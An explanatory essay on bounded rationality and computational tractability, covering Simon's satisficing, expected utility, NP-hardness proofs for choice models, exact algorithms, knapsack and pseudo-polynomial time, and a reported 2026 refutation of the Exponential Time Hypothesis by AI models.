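# Bounded Rationality and Computational Tractability: How to Tell Whether an Ideal Rational Agent Could Exist

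## The ideal agent and the argument against it

Bounded rationality is choice by agents with limited knowledge, time and computing power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957 as an alternative to the perfect rationality of "economic man", an imaginary person who knows every option, foresees what each would bring and can always calculate which is best. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists still build models around such a person. Since the 1970s, critics of these models have been able to use a precise tool, computational complexity theory, which is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. It gives strong grounds to think that no physical thing could do the calculations some of these models require. Finding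 out whether a particular model is one of them takes several separate checks.

### The agent who always picks the best

Expected utility theory puts the idea of choosing the best into a formula. Each possible outcome $o$ has a utility $U(o)$, a number that measures how much the agent prefers it. If the agent performs act $A$, each outcome follows with some probability $P_A(o)$. The expected utility of the act is the average of the utilities, weighted by these probabilities, over the set $O$ of all outcomes:

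$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\, U(o)$$

An ideal agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility and uses no time or memory to find it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies the formula to the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella keeps the walker dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Without it, getting wet is worth 0 and a dry walk with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the ideal agent takes it. If the values are instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the outcomes rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The agent therefore needs to know how much better one outcome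 is than another and how likely each is, as well as how they rank.

With two acts and three outcomes the sums take a few seconds. Simon's worry was about choices with a great many more.

### Simon's objection

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) lists what the classical rules require of a chooser. The chooser must attach a definite pay-off to every outcome, put all the pay-offs in one consistent order, and know either what each option will lead to or the exact odds. Simon wrote that there was a "complete lack of evidence" that people can do these computations, or in fact do them, in choices of any complexity. This was a fairly modest claim, since he had no proof that the computations were out of reach. He also conceded that introspection leaves a gap in the evidence, because the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind.

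Simon proposed instead a chooser with an aspiration level, the minimum that counts as good enough. Somebody selling a house might set the level at 15,000 dollars and accept the first offer that reaches it. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Simon later called this satisficing, which means searching until an option meets the aspiration level and then stopping. He tried the approach on chess, where eight moves by each player allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations. Looking for a good move instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two middle-game positions. Two positions and one player illustrate the approach but hardly test it, though the reduction in search is very large.

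Simon's 1956 paper turned to the chooser's environment. The organism it describes has "neither the senses nor the wits to discover an 'optimal' path", as quoted in Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017), but it still survives. In a later account, which Collins reproduces in *Simon’s Models of My Life*, Simon described the result as a demonstration that fairly simple choice mechanisms could keep an organism alive in an uncertain environment, even if it had several needs with no common measure.

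The house sale also has a catch, which Simon worked out in an appendix. Suppose the seller wants the best possible acceptance price for each day. That price equals what the seller could expect to get by refusing today and setting the best prices from tomorrow on. To calculate it the seller needs the probabilities of all future offers, which is far more than anyone needs in order to say yes or no to a price already fixed. An optimal aspiration level brings back the burden that the aspiration level was there to remove. Simon's own seller starts high, watches the offers and adjusts, with no probability calculations at all. (Whether satisficing is easier in general is a harder question than it looks.)

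### A function and the steps that compute it

Proving that "the chooser cannot do all that" requires separating what a chooser computes from how it computes it. A function pairs every input with an output. An algorithm is a finite step-by-step procedure for computing the output from the input. For example, one function pairs a whole number $x$ with the sum $1 + 2 + \dots + x$. When $x$ is 100, an algorithm that adds the numbers one at a time needs 99 additions. Another algorithm computes the same function with much less work by multiplying $x$ by $x + 1$ and halving the result.

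In *Tractable Cognition*, a dissertation that explains complexity theory to psychologists, van Rooij (2003) draws on the levels of explanation that the vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982. A computational-level model specifies which function a mind computes, while an algorithmic-level model specifies the steps. The theory of the ideal agent belongs to the computational level because it specifies which act the agent chooses but not how the agent arrives at that choice. The fact that people do not consciously list and compare all their options is therefore not an objection to the theory. A serious objection has to apply to every possible way of finding the best option.

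### Input size and search space

A person has $m$ activities in mind for Saturday, some pairs of which clash. Each activity is worth one unit of utility, and a plan that contains a clash is worth nothing. There is no uncertainty. The ideal agent picks the largest set of activities without a clash.

The input size, $n$, is the number of symbols needed to write the problem down. Here the input is a list of the activities and a list of the clashing pairs. The search space is the set of all candidate answers, which here means every possible selection of activities. With $m$ activities there are $2^m$ selections, so ten activities give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion. Each new activity adds only a few lines to the input but doubles the search space.

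How long the choice takes depends heavily on how the problem is written down. Van Rooij's formal version of expected-utility choice takes as input a list of every alternative with its probabilities and utilities. An agent can go through this list once, so the time grows only modestly with the list's length. The explosion comes when a short description, like the one of Saturday, stands for an enormous number of options.

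Complexity theorists study how running time grows with input size $n$. Polynomial time means at most a constant times $n$ to a fixed power, such as $n^2$. Super-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial, and the usual case is exponential time, such as $2^n$. By convention, a problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, though this convention needs its own defence. Van Rooij compares the two kinds of growth on a machine that takes 100 steps a second. For an input of size 20, $n^2$ steps take 4 seconds and $2^n$ steps take almost three hours. At size 30, the times are 9 seconds and four months, and at size 50, they are 25 seconds and roughly 357,000 years. (Her table gives 84,000 years for the last figure, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the comparison.) Faster hardware helps little with exponential growth, because a machine 100 times as fast can handle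 inputs fewer than seven units larger in the same time.

### P, NP and the use of reductions

This doesn't yet show that the Saturday problem is hard. Going through all the plans is one algorithm, and there might be a clever one, as there was for the sum. Showing that no clever algorithm exists is very difficult, so computer scientists mostly rely on an indirect method.

Complexity theorists start from yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person can drop at most $k$ activities and be rid of every clash. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains those where, if the answer is yes, one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The Saturday problem is in NP, because anyone can cross out the dropped activities and look for remaining clashes. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*,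 gives the example of a Sudoku, which can be very hard to fill in but is easy to check. He also warns that NP does not stand for "non-polynomial", a common misreading. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is the P versus NP question, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize attached. Aaronson wrote that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that P and NP differ, although this is an unproven conjecture.

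A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that keeps the answer the same. Van Rooij's worked example starts from the Saturday question, which computer scientists call Vertex Cover. It becomes a question about, say, an office, where one asks whether it is possible to pick at most $k$ people so that everybody else has a friend among them. The translation turns each activity into a person and each clash into a friendship, then adds a newcomer for each of these friendships, whose only friends are the two people in it. Without the newcomers, the answer could change. If three activities all clash with one another, the person has to drop two of them, but picking one of three mutual friends is enough. With the newcomers, a single pick no longer works, because at least one newcomer is not friends with the person picked.

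The same holds in general if we set aside activities that clash with nothing. For each newcomer, we must pick either the newcomer or one of its two friends. Picking a friend is always at least as good, so we can pick only friends. Picking at least one member of every pair is then the same as removing every clash. The translation takes few steps, so a fast method for the office question would also give a fast method for the Saturday question. The office question is therefore at least as hard as the Saturday question. The translation has to run from the old hard problem to the new one, a direction people easily get backwards.

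A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook proved the first such result in 1971, for a problem in logic, and Richard Karp proved that Vertex Cover is NP-hard in 1972. By 2003, van Rooij referred to hundreds of NP-hard problems. Nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and none exists if P and NP differ.

An ideal agent who always found the best plan for Saturday could answer the yes-or-no question at once, by counting the activities that plan leaves out and comparing the number with $k$. Finding the best plan is therefore at least as hard as an NP-hard problem, even when there is no risk and the utilities are easy to add up.

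### The argument in premises

Put together, the case against a model of this kind runs as follows.

1. According to the model, the agent computes a certain function.
2. Every algorithm for that function takes super-polynomial time.
3. The agent meets inputs large enough for this to matter.
4. The agent can take only a bounded number of steps before it has to act.

It follows that the agent does not compute the function, so the model is false as a description of that agent.

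The first premise is hard to avoid, even for economists who treat expected utility theory only as a tool for predicting choices and make no claim about what goes on in the head. If the predictions were right for every input, the agent would be producing the function's outputs by some process, and the second premise covers every process that an algorithm can describe. An economist can reasonably claim instead that the predictions are roughly right most of the time, but that replaces the original function with a vaguer one, which someone then has to specify.

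An NP-hardness proof supports the second premise only if P and NP differ. It also concerns the worst case, the longest running time over all inputs of a given size, so the argument depends heavily on the third premise. Sixty activities with no clashes are a large input but a trivial problem, so the agent has to meet inputs that are both large and hard. This requirement is probably the argument's weakest point. The fourth premise is the safest. Van Rooij bases her whole inquiry on a similar assumption, that thinking is a physical process in which no step is instantaneous.

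The conclusion applies only to expected utility theory as a description of how people choose. The theory is also a norm, an account of how people should choose, and the fact that they don't choose that way does not refute the norm. *Bounded Rationality* compares this to arithmetic, where Peano's axioms set the standard for correct sums even though they describe nobody's reasoning and would be poor material for teaching children. This leaves open whether a standard that no agent could meet keeps its authority.

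Readers can use this argument to judge a model in steps, each addressing one part of the argument.

| Step of the test | Part of the argument | What one has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| State the model as a problem and look for a shortcut | Premises 1 and 2 | Which function is it exactly, and can an algorithm avoid the full search? |
| Choose where tractability ends | Premises 2 and 4 | Is polynomial time the right line for an agent with few steps to spend? |
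| Work out the cost of consistent beliefs, of planning and of playing against others | Premise 2 | How hard are the functions in the standard models? |
| Test the claim that a good enough answer saves the model | Premises 1 and 2 | If the agent computes a more modest function, is that one any easier? |
| Check whether the hard cases arise | Premise 3 | Do agents meet the inputs that make algorithms slow? |
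| Decide what the ideal is still good for | The conclusion | Does the model survive as a norm? |
| Replace the ideal with the best program for a given machine | Premise 4, as a starting point | What is the best that an agent can do within its limits? |
| Judge claims about AI systems that learn | All four premises | Do they hold for a system trained on data, and for the training itself? |

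## State the model as a problem and look for a shortcut

Complexity theory applies to problems with exact inputs and outputs, while most models of choice begin as prose. To show that a model is intractable, someone first has to write down what the agent receives and what counts as a right answer. Van Rooij does this for models in which a person picks several things at once, such as a doctor prescribing a combination of drugs or a customer ordering pizza toppings. She calls the problem Subset Choice, and it generalises a model that the decision theorists Fishburn and LaValle published in 1996.

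In one of her examples, a university department has three posts and five applicants, A to E, whose individual values are 20.2, 22.5, 19.6, 18.4 and 16.3. Some of them work in overlapping fields. Hiring two people who overlap brings in less than the sum of their values, so van Rooij subtracts a cost for the pair. Where three fields overlap, these costs remove the shared part once too often, and a small bonus puts it back. If $w_i$ is the value of applicant $i$ and $w_e$ is the cost or bonus of an overlap $e$, a set $S$ of applicants is worth

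$$V(S) = \sum_{i \in S} w_i + \sum_{e \subseteq S} w_e$$

A, B and C have the highest individual values, 62.3 in total, but overlaps between them reduce their combined value to 55.7. The best choice is B, C and E, worth 56.4, even though E has the lowest individual value of the five. There are ten ways to choose three of the five applicants, few enough to check by hand.

Suppose that 30 people apply and the department can hire as many of them as it likes. If only pairs overlap, the input is 30 values and at most 435 overlaps, but there are more than a billion sets to choose from, as there were with 30 activities on Saturday.

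### A huge search space can be harmless

It is tempting to stop at "more than a billion sets" and declare the model impossible. This would be a mistake. Suppose that none of the applicants overlap, so that the value of a set is the sum of the values of its members. Some values may be negative, for people who would cost the department more than they bring in. With $n$ applicants there are still $2^n$ sets, but the department never has to compare two of them. It goes down the list and hires everyone whose value is above zero:

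$$\max_{S} \sum_{i \in S} w_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(w_i, 0)$$

For 100 applicants, that is 100 yes-or-no decisions instead of a search through $10^{30}$ sets. A limit of three posts adds little work, because the department can hire the three applicants with the highest positive values.

Finding the fastest route is a less obvious case. A walker has to get to a place 20 blocks east and 20 blocks north, and only ever walks east or north. Each stretch of street takes a known time. There are about 138 billion routes. But the walker can reach any corner only from the west or from the south, so the shortest time to the corner at position $(x, y)$ is

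$$T(x,y) = \min\{\,T(x-1,y) + a,\; T(x,y-1) + b\,\}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the times for the last stretch from the west and from the south. (Corners on the edge of the grid have only one way in.) Working outwards from the start, one fills in all 441 corners with 840 additions and 400 comparisons. The method works because a fastest route through a corner must also take a fastest route to that corner, since otherwise one could swap in a better first half. All the slower ways of reaching the corner drop out at once, along with every route that continues from them.

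Both shortcuts rely on a kind of independence. An applicant's value doesn't change with who else gets a job, and the rest of the walk doesn't depend on how the walker reached the corner. Anyone who wants to show that a model is hard has to show that it has no structure, of this kind or any other, that allows a shortcut.

### One point per applicant, minus one per conflict

Overlaps destroy the independence between applicants, and they do so even when all the numbers are as simple as possible. Let each applicant be worth 1 and let each conflicting pair cost 1, so that

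$$V(S) = |S| - (\text{number of conflicting pairs inside } S)$$

This problem is milder than the Saturday problem, where a single clash made the whole plan worthless. Here the department can accept a conflict if it gets enough in return. This extra freedom might make the choice easier.

Van Rooij shows that it doesn't, by a reduction from Independent Set. Given a list of items, a list of conflicting pairs and a number $k$, the problem is to decide whether there are $k$ items with no conflict among them. This is the Saturday question asked about the activities kept instead of the ones dropped, because if dropping all but $k$ activities removes every clash, the $k$ that remain don't clash. Independent Set is therefore NP-hard, just as Vertex Cover is.

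In the translation, each item becomes an applicant, the conflicts stay the same, and the department asks whether some set of applicants is worth at least $k$. We have to check that the department's answer is yes exactly when the answer to the original problem is yes.

Suppose first that there are $k$ items without a conflict. The corresponding applicants are worth $k$ points and lose none, so a set worth at least $k$ exists.

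The other direction takes more care, because a set worth at least $k$ might contain conflicts. If it does, we can drop one applicant from a conflicting pair. This loses one point for the applicant but gains at least one point by removing at least one conflict, so the set's value can't fall. We repeat this until no conflicts remain. The set's value is then its size, which is still at least $k$, so there are $k$ items without a conflict. This procedure considers each conflict at most once and runs in polynomial time.

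Five applicants in a ring, each in conflict with both neighbours, make a good test. Of the 32 possible sets, two are worth 0: the empty set and the full set, whose five conflicts cancel its five points. Twenty are worth 1, and ten are worth 2. Five of those ten are pairs without a conflict, and the other five are trios with one conflict, such as applicants 1, 2 and 4. Dropping applicant 1 from that trio leaves 2 and 4, which are also worth 2. No set is worth 3, and no three applicants are free of conflict, so the two problems agree for every $k$.

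Fishburn and LaValle had already published a reduction from Independent Set, but theirs set the penalty for each conflict at $n^2$. A single conflict then pushes the value of any set below zero, so the model in effect forbids conflicts. Van Rooij's reduction avoids these unrealistically large penalties, so a defender of the model can't blame the hardness on them.

The ring also shows how a hardness proof can fail to apply to a model. A department whose conflicts always form rings has an easy problem, however many people apply. Independent Set takes only polynomial time if no item conflicts with more than two others, as Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Automated Discovery of Branching Rules with Optimal Complexity*. The NP-hardness proof is for the problem that allows any pattern of conflict. If the theory behind a model restricts the pattern, the restriction belongs in the problem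 statement, and the narrower problem needs its own hardness proof.

### From the number of sets to the running time

Most popular accounts of intractability calculate a running time directly from the size of the search space. For example, checking every subset of 50 applicants at a billion subsets a second takes about 13 days. With 100 applicants, it takes about 40,000 years even at $10^{18}$ subsets a second. A machine a thousand times faster can handle only ten more applicants in the same time.

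These figures are right for an agent that looks at every set. But the reduction showed that the highest value equals the size of the largest set without conflicts, so an algorithm can skip every set that contains one. Take an applicant who conflicts with at least three others. If the department leaves this applicant out, $n - 1$ people remain to decide on. If it hires this applicant, the three others must go as well, and at most $n - 4$ remain. The number of cases $C(n)$ therefore obeys

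$$C(n) \le C(n-1) + C(n-4)$$

and grows no faster than about $1.38^n$. Once nobody left has more than two conflicts, the rest is easy. This simple idea already brings 100 applicants down to little more than a day at a billion steps a second.

Much better algorithms exist. In *Exact Algorithms for Maximum Independent Set*, Xiao and Nagamochi (2013) trace the record from Tarjan and Trojanowski's $2^{n/3}$ steps in 1977, or about $1.26^n$, to Robson's $1.2109^n$ in 1986. Their own algorithm takes $1.1996^n$ steps, ignoring a polynomial factor. Before it splits a case in two, it looks for items that it can safely remove. Their analysis also weights items by how many conflicts they have, so that every conflict removed counts as progress. Eleven years later, Gao and colleagues still described $1.1996^n$ as the state of the art. For 100 applicants, going from 1.26 to 1.20 cuts the work by a factor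 of more than a hundred.

At a billion steps a second, and without the polynomial factor, the times are as follows.

| Applicants | Looking at every set, $2^n$ | Xiao and Nagamochi's algorithm, $1.1996^n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 days | 9 millionths of a second |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 0.08 seconds |
| 200 | $5 \times 10^{43}$ years | 74 days |
| 1,000 | $3 \times 10^{284}$ years | $3 \times 10^{62}$ years |

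So "40,000 years for 100 applicants" is no argument against the model, because a good algorithm needs a fraction of a second. But the argument holds for 1,000 applicants, because the good algorithm's running time still grows exponentially. A thousandfold speed-up lets it handle about 38 more applicants instead of ten. A critic of a model should therefore quote the running time of the best known algorithm and say how large the agent's inputs are.

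Even $1.1996^n$ is only an upper bound, and particular inputs can be far easier. *Ramsey number R(4, 20) ≥ 252* (2026) reports an exact search on a network of 186 items, which had to prove that every set of 19 contained a conflict. The search took 1.4 seconds and about 27 million branching steps, compared with the roughly $5 \times 10^{14}$ that the bound allows. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a much larger effort on another NP-hard problem, finding the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a trip in March 2003 that turned out to be the shortest, but proving that no shorter one existed took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single processor. This matters for a theory of choice because an agent might find the best option without being able to know that it is the best.

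### What a proof of hardness leaves open

An NP-hardness proof rules out polynomial time only if P and NP differ, which, as Eurasia Review notes, is unresolved. Even if they do differ, NP-hardness alone doesn't show that a problem takes exponential time, though people often claim it does. It leaves open running times such as $n^{\log_2 n}$ and $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, which grow faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. At a billion steps a second, the first would deal with 100 applicants in about five hours, and the second would deal with 1,000 in about three seconds.

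To exclude them, theorists relied for many years on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values to $n$ true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition offers three ways to satisfy it, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The hypothesis is that, for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps. If the hypothesis is true, solving Independent Set or our department's problem would also take a number of steps whose exponent grows in proportion to $n$.

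The hypothesis is almost certainly false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had refuted it. The algorithms solve 3-SAT, and even count the solutions, in

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, where the $O$ hides a constant factor in the exponent. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog that two theorists write, reports that OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that two other researchers quickly wrote simpler versions. The blogger had not verified the proof but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was dead. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a prominent sceptic of the hypothesis, said that they were helping to organise an independent review.

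The result also applies to the department. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that a refutation also gives an algorithm for Independent Set whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. For large enough $n$, its running time is below $1.1996^n$.

The problem must be enormous before the new method gives a real advantage. The new formula divides the exponent in $2^n$ by $\sqrt{\log n} / \log\log n$. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant left out, this divisor only reaches 2 when $n$ is $2^{256}$, or roughly $10^{77}$. The hidden constants raise the required size much further. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated when Anthropic's method overtakes the best earlier ones. For counting solutions when there are as many conditions as variables, this takes about $2^{420}$ conditions,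 even after several improvements to the method. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is $2^{8{,}600{,}000{,}000}$ variables. This is a single-author preprint written with the help of Claude models, so the exact figures could well be off. Even if they were off by an enormous factor, the method would still be no use to anyone making a decision.

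The episode changes nothing practical for the argument against ideal agents, but it does show that a widely used assumption about hardness can fail. Although the falsity of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't make P equal to NP, the argument's second premise rests on a conjecture of the same general kind.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) argue in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that papers that relied on the hypothesis need only a small repair. They propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. One equivalent form is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent shrinks too slowly relative to $n$. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no algorithm solves Independent Set in $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, so the running time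 behind the three-second solution for 1,000 applicants can't hold at every size.

Two NP-hard models can differ enormously in how much time they take to solve, and Brunner and colleagues also show why the size of a translated problem matters. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size $s$ into a problem of size about $s^b$, the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out running times of $2^{O(L^{1/b - \varepsilon})}$ on inputs of length $L$. The reduction to general Independent Set increases the size only proportionally, so $b = 1$. The standard reduction to Vertex Cover on planar networks, where all the conflicts can be drawn as lines that don't cross, squares the size. With $b = 2$, the proof doesn't rule out a running time of about $2^{\sqrt{L}}$.

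### Knapsack and the length of numbers

A hardness proof may also work only when the numbers in the problem are very long. Suppose the department has no conflicts to consider but has a budget $B$. Applicant $i$ is worth $v_i$ and wants a salary of $s_i$, and the department wants the most valuable set it can afford. This is the knapsack problem, which was on Karp's 1972 list of NP-hard problems.

It has a neat solution all the same. Let $M(i, b)$ be the highest value that the department can get from the first $i$ applicants with a budget of $b$. Either it does without applicant $i$, or it pays the salary and spends the rest on the people before:

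$$M(i,b) = \max\{\,M(i-1,b),\; v_i + M(i-1,\,b-s_i)\,\}$$

If $s_i$ is greater than $b$, only the first option remains. As with the street grid, we fill in a table. If salaries are whole thousands, 100 applicants and a budget of 5 million give 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 entries. Each entry takes an addition and a comparison, so a laptop can fill in the table in well under a second.

A polynomial-time algorithm for this NP-hard problem would settle P versus NP, but this algorithm's running time can grow exponentially with input size, because input size counts symbols. Writing 5,000 takes only four digits, and each further digit makes both the budget and the table ten times larger. If the salaries and the budget have 30 digits, the whole input still fits on a few pages, but the table can have $10^{32}$ entries. Computer scientists call such a running time pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it is polynomial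 in the size of the numbers but not in the number of digits. If the numbers were written as tally marks, the input would be as long as the numbers are large, and the same algorithm would count as polynomial.

A dispute over vision depended on this point. In *Analyzing Vision at the Complexity Level* (1990), John Tsotsos modelled an observer who matches a target against an image. Each pixel has two numbers, its difference from the target and its correlation with the target. The observer has to find a set of pixels whose differences total at most one threshold and whose correlations total at least another. This is the knapsack problem again, with the difference as the salary and the correlation as the value. Tsotsos concluded that visual search without guidance from knowledge of the target is intractable, so a visual system has to use such guidance.

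Paul Kube replied in 1991 with a commentary, *Unbounded Visual Search Is Not Both Biologically Plausible and NP-Complete*. Tsotsos's proof of hardness needs numbers that can grow without limit, but eyes measure brightness with limited precision. With numbers of limited precision, the table method runs in polynomial time, so the proof doesn't apply to the model when its inputs are realistic.

Kube was right about the proof, but the observer's task can still take a long time. For an image of a million pixels with differences of up to 255 each, the threshold could be as high as 255 million, and the table could have about $2.5 \times 10^{14}$ entries. Filling it at a billion entries a second would take about three days. Tsotsos's conclusion that vision needs guidance may well be true, but it has to be argued from speed rather than NP-hardness.

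One can test a hardness proof for this weakness by asking whether it survives when all the numbers are small. The proof for knapsack fails this test. Van Rooij's proof for conflicting applicants passes it, since the only numbers attached to applicants and conflicts are 1 and −1. In her problem the difficulty comes from the pattern of conflicts, and cruder measurements don't remove it. (A pattern with few conflicts, or with some other limit, may still help, which is the idea behind fixed-parameter tractability.)

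### Utility functions that keep choice easy

So far we have tested one value function at a time. The economist Modibo Camara asked the more general question of which utility functions permit tractable choice at all. His *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2022) concerns agents who face many decisions at once, where each combination of choices counts as one option. As Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, summarises the work, the hardness comes from the enormous menu of combinations, and additive separability restores tractability. A utility function is additively separable if one can write it as

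$$u(x_1, \dots, x_n) = u_1(x_1) + \dots + u_n(x_n)$$

This is the department without overlaps. The agent can settle each part separately and be sure that the parts form the best whole.

Camara's main result is that if an agent's choices are tractable and obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the agent behaves as if it were bracketing its choices, which means splitting a large decision into smaller ones and treating each in isolation. On Camara's account, an agent with limited time has to behave this way to be consistent, although psychologists usually regard bracketing as a mistake.

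This heavily restricts the kinds of preference that economists like to assume. A cautious investor cares about total wealth, so a risky share is worth less to her if she already owns others that would fall at the same time. Its value depends on the rest of the portfolio, just as an applicant's value depends on who else the department hires. An economist who assumes that investors have these preferences and choose rationally from any menu of investments has to explain how they do the computation.

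Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman offer a way to resist this in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2011). Economists observe what a consumer buys and infer a utility function that would explain it, since they don't observe the function itself. Liu credits this work with showing that a consumer's problem can be hard because the utility function is represented in a complicated way. For a consumer who buys goods at given prices within a budget, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman proved that if any utility function explains the observed purchases, then so does one that is easy to maximise for every budget. Data of this kind therefore can't show that a consumer is solving a hard problem.

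The result weakens the first premise of the argument against ideal agents. A critic who proves that nobody could maximise a particular hard utility function has refuted that function, but not the claim that consumers maximise *some* utility function. That claim is weak, though, because the easy function matches the hard one on past purchases but may differ from it on the next budget. To predict a new choice, theorists have to commit to a particular function. If they choose one in which conflicts between options reduce utility, as in the department's problem, the hardness proof applies again.

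## Choose where tractability ends

The hardness proofs so far show that certain functions have no polynomial-time algorithm if P and NP differ. Using polynomial time as the limit is a convention, and the proofs count against a model only if that limit is right for the agent the model describes.

A looser limit is computability. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Isaac, Szymanik and Verbrugge (2014), in *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science*, apply this kind of result to people, arguing that if the mind is a physical system, and Turing's idealised computer can carry out every mechanical procedure, then the human mind can solve only computable problems. Some critics suggest that brains can do more, for instance by calculating with infinitely precise quantities. Isaac and colleagues reply that thermal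 noise affects every physical system and rules out such precision. But this limit doesn't help us judge ideal agents, because it allows algorithms that take too long to run, such as going through all $2^n$ sets of applicants.

### Why polynomial time

Polynomial time became the usual boundary of tractability largely because of two papers from 1965. In one, Jack Edmonds gave a method that takes a list of which colleagues can work together and forms as many two-person teams as possible. For $n$ colleagues it takes about $n^4$ steps, although the number of possible pairings grows exponentially. He called polynomial-time algorithms "good" but warned against making this a rigid criterion. In the other, Alan Cobham asked whether multiplication is harder than addition regardless of the machine or method used, and identified the functions computable in polynomial time as a natural class.

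One reason to draw the line at polynomial time is that whether a problem falls within it hardly depends on the machine. To check whether a string of letters reads the same backwards, a machine with a single tape has to go back and forth between the two ends, which takes about $n^2$ steps. A machine with a second tape can copy the string and compare the two in about $n$ steps. The task therefore takes linear time on only one of the machines, but polynomial time on both. More generally, according to the invariance thesis, the time a problem takes on any two reasonable machines differs by at most a polynomial amount. The thesis assumes that the input is written down in a reasonable way, without padding or tally marks. Van Rooij values this independence from the machine because nobody knows exactly what kind of computer the brain is.

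If one polynomial-time procedure feeds its output into another, the combination also runs in polynomial time. Suppose the first takes $n^2$ steps and produces $n^2$ symbols, and the second takes $m^3$ steps on an input of $m$ symbols. Together they take about $n^6$ steps, which is still polynomial. If the limit for tractability were $n^3$, both procedures would be tractable but their combination would not.

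The third reason, a practical one, is that known polynomial-time algorithms tend to have small exponents. Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook, which van Rooij quotes, suggests that this is because most exponential algorithms are variations on exhaustive search, while a polynomial one usually requires some insight into the problem's structure. The table compares $n^2$ with $2^n$ at two processing speeds. It follows van Rooij's table, with the errors for input sizes 50 and 100 corrected.

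| Input size | $n^2$, 100 steps a second | $2^n$, 100 steps a second | $n^2$, 10,000 steps a second | $2^n$, 10,000 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 seconds | 2.9 hours | 0.04 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
| 30 | 9 seconds | 4.1 months | 0.09 seconds | 1.2 days |
| 50 | 25 seconds | 357,000 years | 0.25 seconds | 3,570 years |
| 100 | 1.7 minutes | $4 \times 10^{20}$ years | 1 second | $4 \times 10^{18}$ years |

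On a machine 100 times as fast, the $n^2$ algorithm can handle inputs ten times as large in the same time, while the $2^n$ algorithm can handle inputs only slightly larger.

### The P-Cognition thesis

Many cognitive scientists have applied this limit to the mind. They hold that minds compute only functions that some algorithm can compute in polynomial time, a view van Rooij calls the P-Cognition thesis. Marcello Frixione argued for it explicitly in 2001 and urged psychologists to use it to narrow down their computational-level models. Van Rooij finds the same idea, in some form, in the work of Herbert Simon, Christopher Cherniak, Hector Levesque and John Tsotsos. Szymanik defends the thesis in *Quantifiers in TIME and SPACE* (2009), a study of how people understand words such as "most" and "every".

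Those who accept the thesis disagree about what to do when a model fails the test. Checking whether a set of beliefs is logically consistent is NP-hard, and Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater concluded from this that psychologists should give up logic-based models of everyday reasoning. Levesque concluded from similar results only that the logic needs adjusting. Van Rooij agrees with Levesque, because a hardness proof refutes one function, not the framework it belongs to. This seems right, and it fits the example of the ring of applicants, where a narrower problem turned out to be easy.

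People sometimes appear to solve problems that are intractable in general. Isaac and colleagues would take this as evidence that people are solving a different, simpler problem. A sceptic could equally take it as evidence that the limit of tractability has been put in the wrong place. People's apparent success doesn't settle which interpretation is right, so the limit has to be defended on other grounds.

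### Is polynomial time too generous?

An algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps is officially tractable, but it needs about $10^{30}$ steps for an input of size 2. One that takes $2^n$ steps is faster for every input size from 2 to 995.

Van Rooij's position allows for some impractical polynomial-time algorithms, as long as all exponential-time algorithms are impractical. A model's critics can accept this, because they use the limit only to rule models out. It helps the model's defenders less, because finding a polynomial-time algorithm removes one objection but doesn't show that the agent can run the algorithm in time.

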